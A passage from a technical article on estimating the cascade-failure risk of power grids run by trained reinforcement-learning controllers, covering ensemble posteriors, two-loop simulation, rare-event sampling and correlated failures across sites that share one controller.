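| The recipe | Policies retrained from the recipe |
| The recipe and a log | Retrained policies, reweighted by the logged actions |
| Only a log | A posterior from the log, with a prior over recipes that the analyst has to choose |
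| No trained controller yet | A forecast over recipes and seeds |

A posterior over environments can help with the forecast in the last row. If the vendor plans to fit a grid simulator to data and train a controller in it, the analyst can draw several plausible simulators from the posterior and train policies in each. A posterior over values matters when the vendor's algorithm uses one to explore, because it then affects which policies the recipe produces.

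With only a log, two analysts who choose different priors can fit it equally well and still get very different cascade probabilities.

### Approximating a posterior over network weights

An analyst without the recipe might build candidates by training networks on the log, and would then want a posterior over the networks' weights. For a network with parameters θ and data D, the posterior is proportional to the prior p(θ) times the likelihood p(D | θ). Large networks have too many parameters to calculate the posterior exactly, so researchers approximate it.

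Sampling methods explore the possible weights step by step. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, the algorithm proposes a small change to the weights, accepts it if the change raises the product of prior and likelihood, and sometimes accepts it otherwise. Over a long enough run, the share of time the algorithm spends in each region matches that region's posterior probability. For a large network, the run may have to be impractically long.

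Variational inference replaces sampling with a search for the best approximation of a convenient shape. It chooses a distribution r(θ) that maximises

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim r}\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(r(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big) .$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. A common choice for r, called mean-field, is an independent bell curve for each weight. If there are two separate groups of good solutions, one that opens line 7 in an emergency and one that doesn't, this distribution will often cover one group and miss the other.

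The Laplace approximation has a similar limitation. It centres a bell curve on one trained network and sets the curve's width from how sharply the training loss rises around that network. This gives a posterior only if the loss corresponds to the logarithm of a probability. Bui and colleagues raise this objection to using the approximation with the usual training loss of diffusion models, and they describe their own version, which uses a policy's training loss, as a proxy. The same problem applies to reinforcement learning in general, because a reward isn't a probability of observing data, although a log of actions does supply a likelihood.

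Other methods train several networks. Bootstrapping trains each network on a different resample of the data, so the networks should differ most where the result depends on a few records. But if the log contains no double outages, none of the resamples will either. Randomised priors add a fixed random function to each network's output to make the networks differ in such states. Training teaches the network to cancel the random function wherever there are data, but elsewhere the function still affects the output. How much the networks' outputs differ in an emergency then depends largely on the size of the random functions, which the analyst has to choose.

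Deep ensembles are a simpler approach in which the researcher trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and gives them equal weight. Retraining a controller with the vendor's known recipe and new seeds looks almost the same in practice, but its purpose is to show which networks the vendor's procedure produces, whereas a deep ensemble is supposed to show which networks are plausible given the data.

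### Do independently trained networks approximate a posterior?

Training doesn't follow Bayes' rule, so there is no obvious reason for the trained networks to match a posterior. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) lists several ways the two can differ. Different starting points may lead to the same solution, distinct solutions may have very different posterior probabilities, and training discards suboptimal networks near each solution even if they are almost as plausible. The general formula in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) weights each model by its probability, and weighting all models equally is a special case.

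The weights can greatly change a risk estimate. Suppose training reaches a sound solution and a dangerous one equally often, but the dangerous one has a posterior probability of 5%. With the cascade probabilities used earlier, 1% and 30%, equal weights give an average of 15.5%, while posterior weights give 2.45%.

Defenders of deep ensembles argue that finding the distinct solutions matters more than weighting them exactly. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) says that ensembles are widely regarded as the best-performing method in practice, and that they can beat mean-field approximations because their members may cover several groups of solutions. Ni and colleagues give the same reason for using an equally weighted ensemble as their posterior over environments, and they cite evidence that ensemble disagreement remains reliable when conditions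 change. Their algorithm performed about as well as the leading cautious methods across 33 data sets and set new records on seven. These results support using ensembles to train controllers, but they are only indirect evidence about the weighting.

Coverage isn't guaranteed either. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) identifies keeping the members diverse as the main difficulty with deep ensembles. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) tries to restore some of the networks that training discards by surrounding each trained network with a small distribution of nearby networks.

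Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues offer a more direct defence by proving that a deep ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging if the prior is also learned from the data. The penalty in the formula for variational inference disappears when the prior equals r, and a completely flexible prior can always be set equal to r. Only the fit to the data then matters, so the best r puts all its probability on the networks with the highest likelihood. An ensemble does this if every training run reaches that maximum.

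The proof is of limited use to a risk analyst because it holds for any weighting of the best-fitting networks, so it gives no reason to weight them equally. It holds even if one network gets all the weight, which would leave no uncertainty about the policy. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues themselves call the learned prior particularly strong.

Recent theory gives reason to doubt that disagreement between networks measures uncertainty. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) study random-feature models, which are simplified networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. They prove that when these models have more features than data points, an infinitely large ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance between members measures how far the predictions of a model of limited width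 tend to be from those of the infinitely wide one. This variance has no standard Bayesian meaning in general, although it does under the common assumption that the features follow a normal distribution.

These results are exact only for random-feature models with no penalty on large weights. Dern and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in ordinary neural networks trained on housing data. They also cite experiments in which an ensemble of four image classifiers behaved much like one classifier four times as wide, including on unfamiliar images.

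*Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019) offers an older explanation for the success of ensembles that doesn't involve a posterior. It argues that ensembles do well because their members differ, and that Bayesian averaging isn't the best way to predict when none of the candidate models is correct.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter to an analyst who knows the vendor's training recipe. If the recipe produces dangerous policies half the time and the vendor installs the policy from a run it didn't select, the right prior weight on a dangerous policy is 50%, even if a Bayesian posterior over networks would give it 5%. The variance that Dern and colleagues describe is also useful to this analyst, because it measures how much training runs differ. It shrinks as the models get wider, so an analyst who retrained a wider network than the vendor's could underestimate how far the deployed controller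 might be from a typical copy.

The dispute does matter to an analyst who has only a log. An analyst who trained twenty networks on the log and weighted them equally would measure how much their own training runs vary, which may be a poor guide to the vendor's controller.

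## How does uncertainty about the policy enter a cascade probability?

A two-loop simulation can estimate the cascade probability from a policy distribution q(π). The outer loop draws a policy, and the inner loop simulates that policy under many random disturbances. Engineers already use this method to assess nuclear plants, with an uncertain quantity such as a failure rate in the outer loop. A policy can replace that quantity, but each new policy then requires a training run, and two policies may fail after different disturbances.

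### The two loops

Let M be the number of policies and N the number of disturbances that each one faces. The analyst draws a policy $\pi_i$ from q and keeps it fixed while the simulator generates N disturbances, each with its own initial outages, weather and demand. If $X_i$ of them end in a cascade, $X_i/N$ is an estimate of $p(\pi_i)$. After doing this for all M policies, the analyst can report the mean of the estimates, their spread, and the share above a limit c that the utility considers unacceptable:

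$$\hat p_i=\frac{X_i}{N},\qquad \hat p=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat p_i,\qquad \widehat{\Pr}\big(p(\pi)>c\big)=\frac{\text{number of } \hat p_i \text{ above } c}{M}.$$

(If the policies have unequal weights, the mean and the share become weighted sums.)

Drawing a new policy for every disturbance would also give the right mean. But with only one result per policy, the analyst couldn't tell an ensemble of slightly risky policies from an ensemble with one very risky member.

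No published study appears to have run a set of separately trained policies through a cascade simulation in this way, even for a single power grid. Meng, Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation*, come closest. They built a simulator of multi-stage cascades, used reinforcement learning to mitigate them, and tested the method on grids with 14 and 118 buses. They do not list a comparison of separate training runs among their contributions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a stress test that removes lines at the start of an episode, but the repeats it describes are test episodes with different random seeds, not separate training runs.

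Some grid research varies the policy but does not measure cascades. The benchmark *PowerZooJax* (2026) has a small two-loop design, with five training seeds and 10 to 50 test episodes for each, and measures quantities such as costs and overloads. Even if it counted cascades, 250 episodes would be too few, because at a rate of 0.2% per episode there is a 61% chance of seeing none. The benchmark *RL2Grid* (2025) reports average survival rates, but its algorithms did not all train for the same number of steps because computing time was limited. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) uses epistemic uncertainty to switch from the learned policy to a conventional optimiser when the uncertainty in a given state passes a threshold. The policy and optimiser together count as one controller, as do the chemistry robot and its backup.

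### Probability of frequency

The reasoning behind the two loops goes back to nuclear risk assessment. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, separate two ideas that are both called probability. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, including trials imagined in a thought experiment, and "probability" for a degree of belief. Someone about to toss a coin can give the probability of heads on the next toss as a single number, but to say what percentage of 10,000 tosses will be heads, they would have to give a curve showing how likely each percentage is. The mean of that curve is the probability of heads on the next toss, but the mean doesn't determine the curve.

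In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, p(π) is a frequency, the share of line losses that would end in a cascade if a controller with policy π faced them repeatedly. Since the analyst doesn't know π, q(π) supplies the probabilities, and the two-loop simulation produces a "probability of frequency".

The same approach can cover cascades of every size. For each policy, the analyst plots how often a disturbance disables at least x lines, for every value of x. An ensemble of 20 policies gives 20 curves, and at each size the analyst can read off the frequency that 90% of the policies stay below. Kaplan and Garrick argue that the risk is this whole family of curves, and that reducing it to one number loses a great deal of information. They also object to defining risk as probability times consequence. A controller that blacks out 100,000 customers after 1% of line losses has the same average damage as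 one that blacks out 1,000 customers after every line loss, but a utility would hardly consider them equivalent.

### An example with twenty policies

Suppose an analyst trains 20 policies and runs each through 1,000 disturbances, with the following invented results.

| Number of policies | Cascades per policy | Estimated p(π) | Share of all cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 2 | 10 | 1% | 8% |
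| 1 | 200 | 20% | 79% |

The 20,000 runs contain 254 cascades, so the mean is 1.27%. The median is 0.2%, and a single policy causes 79% of the cascades. To estimate the probability that the next line loss leads to a cascade, the utility should use the mean. The median describes what its controller is probably like, but would be a poor basis for deciding whether to install it.

Reporting only a percentile can also hide the dangerous policy. *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty* (Zhu, Liu and Zhou, 2017) proposes two summaries of the worst cases for decisions that are hard to reverse: a high percentile of the inner-loop averages, and the mean of the results beyond that percentile. Here the 95th percentile is the 19th of the 20 sorted estimates, which is 1%, but the mean of the worst 5% is 20%.

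The precision of the mean depends on what the analyst treats as the sampling unit. If all 20,000 runs were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0127\times 0.9873}{20{,}000}}\approx 0.0008 ,$$

or 0.08 percentage points. But the 1,000 runs with the dangerous policy share the same policy, so their 200 cascades are not 200 separate pieces of evidence about how common such policies are. Treating the 20 policies as the sampling unit, the analyst finds that their estimates have a standard deviation of 4.42 percentage points. Dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 0.99 points, more than 12 times as large. For estimating the mean, the 20,000 runs are worth about as much as 130 independent ones, each with a newly drawn policy.

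Even with the right standard error, the usual normal interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.7% to 3.2%, and a probability can't be negative. A bootstrap that resamples whole policies avoids negative values and gives about 0.2% to 3.3%. But more than a third of the resamples leave out the dangerous policy, and none can contain a policy worse than the ones the analyst trained.

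Reporting the dangerous policy separately is more informative. Finding one such policy in 20 is consistent, at the 95% level, with a true share from about 0.1% to 25%. If dangerous policies all have a cascade probability of 20% and the others average 0.28%, the overall mean could be from about 0.3% to 5%. The upper end of this range is well above that of either interval.

### Separating differences between policies from chance

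Let Y equal 1 if a disturbance ends in a cascade and 0 if it doesn't. For a known policy, Y has mean p(π) and variance p(π)(1 − p(π)). When the policy is unknown, the total variance is the average of the variances within policies plus the variance of the means between policies:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_q\big[p(\pi)(1-p(\pi))\big]}_{\sigma_W^2}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_q\big(p(\pi)\big)}_{\sigma_B^2}.$$

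The two terms are $\mathbb E[p]-\mathbb E[p^2]$ and $\mathbb E[p^2]-\bar p^2$, so they add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, the variance of any yes-or-no event with probability $\bar p$. If the 20 policies were the only possible ones, the terms would be 0.01069 and 0.00185, so differences between policies would account for about 15% of the variance in the outcome of a single line loss.

They account for far more of the variance in the estimated mean. Averaging N disturbances for each policy divides the within-policy variance by N but leaves the between-policy variance unchanged, so

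$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{M}\left(\sigma_B^2+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{N}\right).$$

With 1,000 disturbances per policy, the between-policy part makes up over 99% of the total. Adding more disturbances for the same 20 policies could lower the standard error only from 0.987 to 0.985 percentage points.

Xie, Nelson and Barton (2020), in *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation*, explain that in ordinary simulations, such as models of queues, extra runs reduce the error from chance, but only more real-world data can reduce the error from uncertain inputs. Similarly, training more policies for an ensemble gives a more precise estimate of the average over q(π) but leaves q(π) as wide as before. If 5% of the policies that a recipe produces are dangerous, the utility's controller still has a 5% chance of being dangerous after the analyst has trained a thousand policies. To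 change that probability, the analyst needs information about the deployed controller itself.

The observed spread between policies is on average too large, because it includes chance, just as the spread between recipes includes differences between seeds. Lam and Qian (2018), in *Subsampling to Enhance Efficiency in Input Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a standard correction from the analysis of variance. Applied to cascades, it is

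$$\hat\sigma_B^2=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\hat p_i-\hat p)^2-\frac{V}{N},\qquad V=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{N}{N-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i).$$

Here V/N is an estimate of the noise from the inner loop. In the example, the first term is 0.0019496 and V/N is 0.0000107, which leaves 0.0019389. The correction hardly matters because the dangerous policy differs so much from the others. Among the other 19 policies, though, noise makes up about 44% of the observed variance. If the policies are very similar, the corrected estimate can be negative, which means that the simulation detected no difference between them.

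These formulas assume that every policy faces its own random disturbances. Giving all policies the same 1,000 disturbances makes them easier to compare, and *PowerZooJax* pairs its test episodes for this purpose. But if the shared set contains too many severe storms, every estimate rises, and adding policies won't remove the error.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose that training a policy costs $c_T$ and simulating one disturbance costs $c_R$. The total cost is $C=M(c_T+Nc_R)$. Solving for M and substituting into the variance of the mean gives

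$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_B^2c_T+\sigma_W^2c_R+\sigma_B^2c_R N+\frac{\sigma_W^2c_T}{N}\right).$$

Only the last two terms depend on N. One rises with N and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of runs per policy is

$$N^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_R}\times\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_B^2}} .$$

In the example, the within-policy variance is about 5.5 times the between-policy variance. If training a policy takes as much compute as simulating 10,000 disturbances, N* is about 235. A larger compute budget should be used to train more policies, with the same number of runs for each.

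At that ratio, the choice of N makes little difference. The budget for 20 policies with 1,000 runs each would cover 21 policies with 235 runs each, reducing the standard error only from 0.99 to 0.97 percentage points. If training a policy took only as much compute as 100 runs, N* would be about 23. The same reallocation would then increase the number of policies from 20 to 178 and reduce the standard error to about 0.37 points.

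The analyst has to estimate the two variances from a pilot study before using the formula, and those estimates can be badly off. If the pilot had contained only the 19 safer policies, the between-policy variance would have looked more than 500 times smaller, and the formula would have given about 2,800 runs per policy. The analyst would have used more of the budget to measure safe policies precisely and less to look for dangerous ones. With so few policies, it is safer to choose N below the calculated value than above it.

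A different allocation, with more runs per policy, is better for estimating the chance that p(π) exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5% and the estimates in the table are the true values, so that three of the 20 policies, or 15%, exceed it. With 100 runs per policy, a single cascade gives an estimate of 1%, which is over the limit. A policy with a true rate of 0.2% has an 18% chance of at least one cascade, so on average about three of the 17 safest policies would appear to exceed the limit. The expected share of policies that appear to exceed it would be 27% instead of 15%. Training more policies would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. With 1,000 runs per policy, the expected share falls to 16%.

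*Optimal Nested Simulation Experiment Design via Likelihood Ratio Method* (Feng and Song, 2020) summarises Lee's 1998 analysis of this problem. With M policies and N simulation runs per policy, the bias in an exceedance probability shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the variance in proportion to 1/M. The mean squared error is therefore roughly $a/N^2+b/M$ for constants a and b. If simulation runs use the whole budget, the best N grows as the budget to the power 1/3, and the best M as the budget to the power 2/3. With a budget 1,000 times larger, the best design has 10 times as many runs per policy and 100 times as many policies.

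Adding a training cost changes this less than one might expect. Substituting $M=C/(c_T+Nc_R)$ into the error and minimising over N gives

$$N^3=\frac{2aC}{b\,c_R} .$$

The best number of runs per policy, N, does not depend on how much of the budget each policy takes to train. For a given budget, more demanding training only reduces the number of policies. Multiplying the budget by eight doubles the best N for estimating the exceedance probability but leaves it unchanged for estimating the mean.

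Lee's result gives a rate of growth, but the constants a and b are usually unknown. Such theory also tends to assume that the possible values are spread smoothly. For example, Zhu and colleagues assume a smooth density near the percentile they estimate. An ensemble that splits into sound and faulty policies may have no values near the limit, and classifying the policies correctly can then take far fewer runs.

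Analysts can also save runs by dividing them unequally among the policies. Feng and Song describe a scheme by Broadie and colleagues that keeps assigning runs to whichever case is closest to the threshold, relative to its estimation error. With a limit of 1%, the next runs should go to the two policies that produced exactly 10 cascades, because the policy that produced 200 is plainly over the limit.

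Other ways of saving computation are harder to transfer to policies. Xie and colleagues avoid simulating every possible input by fitting an equation that predicts the simulation's average result from the inputs. In their queueing example, 13 numbers describe all the inputs. A policy network has far more weights, and no short list of numbers is known to predict its cascade probability. Lam and Qian need fewer runs because they resample smaller data sets and rescale the variance, which works because the variance they estimate is inversely proportional to the amount of data. The variance between training seeds needn't shrink that way, so rescaling it could give a wrong answer.

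### When cascades are rare

A thousand disturbances are enough to estimate a cascade probability of 20%, but a sound policy may produce no cascades in a sample that size. In Hines and colleagues' simulations of the Polish grid, only about one double outage in 1,300 led to any further outage, so nearly half of all random samples of 1,000 double outages would contain no such case.

Importance sampling makes dangerous disturbances more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If disturbance x has probability h(x) in reality and g(x) in the simulation, each cascade counts as h(x)/g(x) instead of 1:

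$$p(\pi)=\sum_x g(x)\,\frac{h(x)}{g(x)}\,\Pr(\text{cascade}\mid x,\pi).$$

The g(x) factors cancel, so the estimate is correct on average as long as the simulation can produce every disturbance that might cause a cascade. Its precision depends on whether g puts more probability on the disturbances that are dangerous for the policy under test.

For example, a grid might have 20 lines, each equally likely to be the one that fails. Policy A has a 20% chance of a cascade after losing line 3 and none after losing any other line, so its cascade probability is 1%. An analyst who has studied policy A might simulate the loss of line 3 in 98.1% of runs and each of the other losses in 0.1%. Over 1,000 runs, this reduces the standard error of policy A's estimated cascade probability from 0.31 to 0.06 percentage points.

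Suppose policy B fails in the same way after losing line 9. Its cascade probability is also 1%, but the simulation removes line 9 only about once in 1,000 runs. The analyst has an 82% chance of seeing no cascade, in which case the estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero and the output shows no sign of a problem. Otherwise, each cascade counts as 50, and the estimate is 5% or more. These estimates average out to the correct 1%, but an analyst who tests policy B once will probably conclude that it is safe. Ordinary sampling would almost certainly have revealed the problem, since it would produce about ten cascades.

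To guard against this, the analyst can draw half the disturbances from their real distribution and half from the tuned one. No cascade then has an importance weight above 2, and the chance of missing policy B's failures altogether falls to about 0.6%. The analyst can instead run a pilot with ordinary sampling for each policy and tune the sampler separately for each one.

Feng and Song use the same kind of weighting to reuse simulation runs. A run with one stochastic policy can count towards the estimate for another if the analyst multiplies its result by the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give to its actions. These ratios can become extreme. If one policy takes an action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, three such decisions give a weight of 729. Feng and Song warn that some of these estimates have infinite variance, and their method ignores the pairs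 of policies for which that happens. It also assumes a fixed number of random inputs, whereas longer cascades involve more decisions. With deterministic policies, a run can't be reused if the two policies would have acted differently at any point.

Splitting, another method for rare events, divides the route to a large cascade into stages. Suppose a cascade has to pass through three, six and then ten lost lines, and the chance of reaching each stage from the one before is 10%. The overall probability is 0.1%, so 3,000 ordinary runs would produce about three cascades. With splitting, the analyst runs 1,000 simulations, saves the states of the roughly 100 that reach the first stage, starts 1,000 new runs from those states, and repeats the process from the second stage to the third. About 100 runs succeed at each stage, and multiplying the three success rates gives the probability of a cascade.

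The saved states must include the controller's memory, if it has any. The stages must also suit the policy. If they track the load on line 3, a cascade that begins at line 9 may show no progress until it is too late to split the run. Splitting also needs randomness after the initial outage. In the simulator of Sami and colleagues, the most overloaded line always trips next, so copies of a run with a deterministic policy would all end the same way.

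In *A Kinetic Monte Carlo Approach for Simulating Cascading Transmission Line Failure*, Roth, Barajas-Solano and colleagues (2019) report that recent cascade research uses both importance sampling and splitting, and develop an alternative. They treat a line failure as the moment when small random fluctuations push the grid out of a safe region. For weak fluctuations of strength τ, the average time to failure grows roughly as exp(V/τ), where V is the height of the energy barrier the grid must cross. If V/τ is 10, halving τ raises it to 20 and lengthens the average time to failure by a factor of about 22,000. Roth and colleagues find the barrier by optimisation instead of waiting for failures, then combine the failure rates of individual lines into a model of cascades. Their model has no learned controller, and adding one would require recalculating the rates for each arrangement of lines that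 the policy's switching creates.

A simpler statistical model, fitted to a limited number of simulated cascades, can estimate the probability of larger ones. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) models each outage as independently causing a random number of further outages, with an average of λ in the simplest version. The paper estimates such averages from simulated cascades and uses them to predict the distribution of cascade sizes. On a 118-bus grid, this took far fewer simulations than counting the large cascades directly. The paper suggests that the same model could describe outages that spread between power, communications, gas, water and transport networks.

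For a policy ensemble, the analyst could estimate λ separately for each policy. Small differences in λ would matter. If the number of further outages caused by each outage follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, as Qi and colleagues assume, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the chance that one outage grows to ten or more from about 0.4% to 3.5%. But the model also assumes that each outage spreads independently of the others, and a controller that handles the first overload well and the second badly would violate this. The analyst should therefore check the predictions against full simulations for several policies before relying on them.

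### Which unknowns belong in the outer loop?

Some engineers object that the spread from a two-loop simulation depends on an arbitrary choice of which variables go in the outer loop. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* illustrates this with a pipe that leaks after a crack starts and grows through the wall. The crack's starting time and growth rate are both random. The bounds on the probability of a leak are very different depending on which of the two is in the outer loop, but the mean is the same.

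Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, tested the objection on a more detailed model of a pipe weld in a nuclear plant. They calculated the pressure at which the weld would rupture after 60 years, using 3,000 outer draws with 3,000 inner draws each, and repeated the calculation for eight classifications of the inputs. When they pooled the nine million results for each classification, the eight distributions were almost identical. But a cautious plant operator might use the pressure that the inner-loop mean has a 95% chance of exceeding, and this figure varied between classifications by more than 30 megapascals, about twice the plant's operating pressure. They conclude that engineers who want to keep the distinction need a more consistent basis for it.

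In a cascade estimate, one reasonable way to assign an unknown to the outer or inner loop is by whether it stays the same from one line loss to the next. The deployed policy does, until the vendor replaces it, so it belongs in the outer loop. The weather changes, so it belongs in the inner loop, as do the random choices of a stochastic policy. A related distinction, from the University of Waterloo, is between problems where the probability is a fixed number and problems where it is itself uncertain. With a known policy and a known grid model, p(π) is a fixed number, and moving the weather to the outer loop would only make it look uncertain. Suppose a known policy has a cascade probability of 1% on the hottest fifth of days and zero on the rest. Its overall probability is exactly 0.2%, but with the weather in the outer loop, the simulation would show a 20% chance that the probability is 1%.

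The policy is rarely the only fixed unknown. The analyst may also be unsure of the true line ratings, or of how likely an overloaded line is to trip. These unknowns also belong in the outer loop, where the spread then combines uncertainty about the policy and the grid. Lam and Qian describe how to isolate the effect of one input by varying it while holding the others fixed. For policies, it is better to run each one with several grid models, because some policies may be dangerous only when the ratings are lower than expected. Combining 20 policies with five grid models gives 100 cases but takes only 20 training runs.

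Treating the policy as if it changed at random with every line loss understates the risk of repeated cascades, as the earlier example of two line losses showed. If the grid in the 20-policy example has ten line losses while the same controller is in service, this treatment gives a 12% chance of at least one cascade and a 0.7% chance of two or more. Keeping the policy fixed across the ten losses lowers the chance of at least one to 7.1% but raises the chance of two or more to 3.2%. The expected number of cascades is 0.127 either way, but with a fixed policy they are concentrated in the few cases where the utility has installed a dangerous controller. A similar concentration can occur across sites that all run the same controller.

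## What changes when many sites run the same controller?

If a vendor installs one controller on the grids of several regions, any fault in its policy is present in all of them. Sharing the controller doesn't change the average cascade probability for each grid, but the chance that several grids fail together can be many times higher than an analyst would calculate by treating their failures as independent.

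### Shared and independent draws

Suppose 2% of the policies in q(π) are dangerous. After a line loss, a dangerous policy lets a cascade develop half the time, and the other policies always prevent one. Each site is one region's grid, and it fails if its line loss ends in a cascade. The average probability of failure at one site is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%.

Suppose two unconnected sites each lose a line. With a shared draw, the analyst samples one policy in each outer run of the two-loop simulation and gives it to both sites. There is a 2% chance that the policy is dangerous, and both sites then fail with probability 0.25, so the chance of a double failure is 0.5%. With independent draws, each site gets its own policy, and the chance of a double failure is 0.01², or 0.01%.

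| Outcome | Shared draw | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| A given site fails | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two sites fail | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| All of three sites fail | 0.25% | 0.0001% |
| At least one of two sites fails | 1.5% | 1.99% |

The last row shows the opposite pattern because the expected number of failures across the two sites is 0.02 in both cases, but with a shared policy the failures tend to happen together, so there are fewer occasions with any failure. The shared policy is worse if losing two regions at once does far more than twice the damage of losing one, as it may when regions lend each other repair crews and spare transformers. It is slightly better if the utility most wants to avoid having even one blackout.

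The contrast grows with the number of sites. NRC's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a set of lecture slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives a formula for the number of heads in m tosses of a coin whose bias is uncertain. The same formula gives the probability that n of m sites fail under a shared draw:

$$\Pr(n\text{ of }m)=\int\binom{m}{n}\,p(\pi)^n\,\big(1-p(\pi)\big)^{m-n}\,q(\pi)\,d\pi .$$

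When 100 sites run the same controller, there is a 98% chance that none fail and nearly a 2% chance that 40 or more do. With independent draws, the chance of five or more failures is only about 0.34%. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen demonstrate this kind of dependence with two examples. One is about a system of components, which is the kind of problem posed by line losses at many sites. The other is about reliability over time, which is the kind posed by repeated line losses at one site.

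A failure at one site is evidence about the policy at all of them, so failures at different sites are dependent even though the sites don't physically influence each other. If the first site fails, the policy must be dangerous, and the chance of failure at the second rises from 1% to 50%. If the first site survives, that chance falls to about 0.5%. Borgonovo and Smith, in *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, include this kind of learning in a measure of a component's importance, which is the expected risk after the component has failed divided by the expected risk beforehand. When the risk is failure at the second site, the first site has an importance of 50.

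### The state-of-knowledge correlation

Nuclear engineers met the same problem with pumps and valves. A plant contains many valves of one type, and analysts usually estimate a single failure probability for all of them from pooled records. If the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for every valve. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, call this the state-of-knowledge correlation and base part of their account on a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan. (A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, is a model of how failures combine to cause an accident.)

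Their example has two valves in parallel, and the system fails only if neither opens. Let X be the uncertain failure probability that both valves share. The average probability of system failure is

$$\mathbb E[X^2]=\big(\mathbb E[X]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(X),$$

but an analyst who draws a separate value for each valve gets only the first term. With data from the 1981 paper, the average of X is 0.0015 and the system fails with probability 6.0 × 10⁻⁶. Separate draws give 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, too low by a factor of 2.7. They also understate the variance of the result by a factor of about 51.

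For two components, the correct average is 1 + c² times the naive one, where c is the standard deviation of X divided by its mean. For the valves, c is about 1.3. In the two-site example it is 7, so the shared draw gives 50 times as many double failures. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, explain that engineers can replace an uncertain parameter with its mean once c is small enough. How small it has to be depends on the number of sites. If p(π) follows a lognormal distribution with c = 0.3, using the mean understates the chance of two failures by about 8% and the chance of ten failures by a factor of 48.

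Borgonovo and Smith give conditions under which plugging in average values is safe. Each component's probability must depend only on its own parameters, the analyst's uncertainty about those parameters must be independent, and the plugged-in values must be the true averages. Sites with the same controller violate the first condition, however carefully the analyst estimates the average.

The error can also remove a risk from the analysis. Risk models of nuclear plants contain so many combinations of failures that analysts discard those below a cut-off, and Drouin and colleagues warn that ignoring the correlation can push an important combination below it. In the two-site example, the double failure has a probability of 0.5%, but a cascade study that used independent draws and dropped every outcome with a probability under 0.1% would discard it.

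NRC's index page for *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs*, reviewed in August 2026, still lists the 2017 revision as the latest. In 2008, EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, quoted an industry standard that required plants to account for the correlation when it was significant. NRC endorses standards of this kind, with exceptions. EPRI also quotes an NRC guide that lets analysts skip the full calculation if they can show that most accident sequences don't contain several events with the same uncertain parameter. A study of simultaneous cascades could not use that exemption, because whenever two sites fail, both failures depend on the same policy.

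### Storms and demand peaks

The 0.5% figure assumes that the sites fail independently once the policy is fixed, so the chance of a double failure under policy π is p(π)². A storm or heatwave that covers both regions breaks this assumption. Suppose the dangerous policies always fail at peak demand and never otherwise, and half of all line losses happen at peaks. Each site still fails half the time under a dangerous policy. But if one storm takes out a line in both regions on the same evening, either both fail or neither does, and the chance of a double failure is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. The chance that ten regions in the same storm all fail is also 1%, compared with about 0.002% if their demand peaks were unrelated.

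The analyst should therefore draw the regional weather and demand once in each inner run and derive every site's local conditions from them. If power flows between the sites, outages at one can also overload another, so the simulation has to treat them as a single grid.

Nuclear analysts call failures with a shared physical origin common-cause failures. Drouin and colleagues insist that a model include them in addition to the state-of-knowledge correlation, because accounting for one doesn't account for the other. Analysts usually model these failures statistically. *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) describes a model that records what fraction of failure events involve one component, two components and so on, without specifying why they failed together. Such data are sparse. In an example with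 four components and 36 failure events, 35 events involved a single component and the other involved two. The estimated fraction of events that disable all four was 0.1% with one prior and 2.5% with another. A cascade simulation can do better for the causes it represents, such as the storm and the policy, because it can calculate how often they produce joint failures, but it can't account for causes the analyst left out.

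### Sampling rules for related controllers

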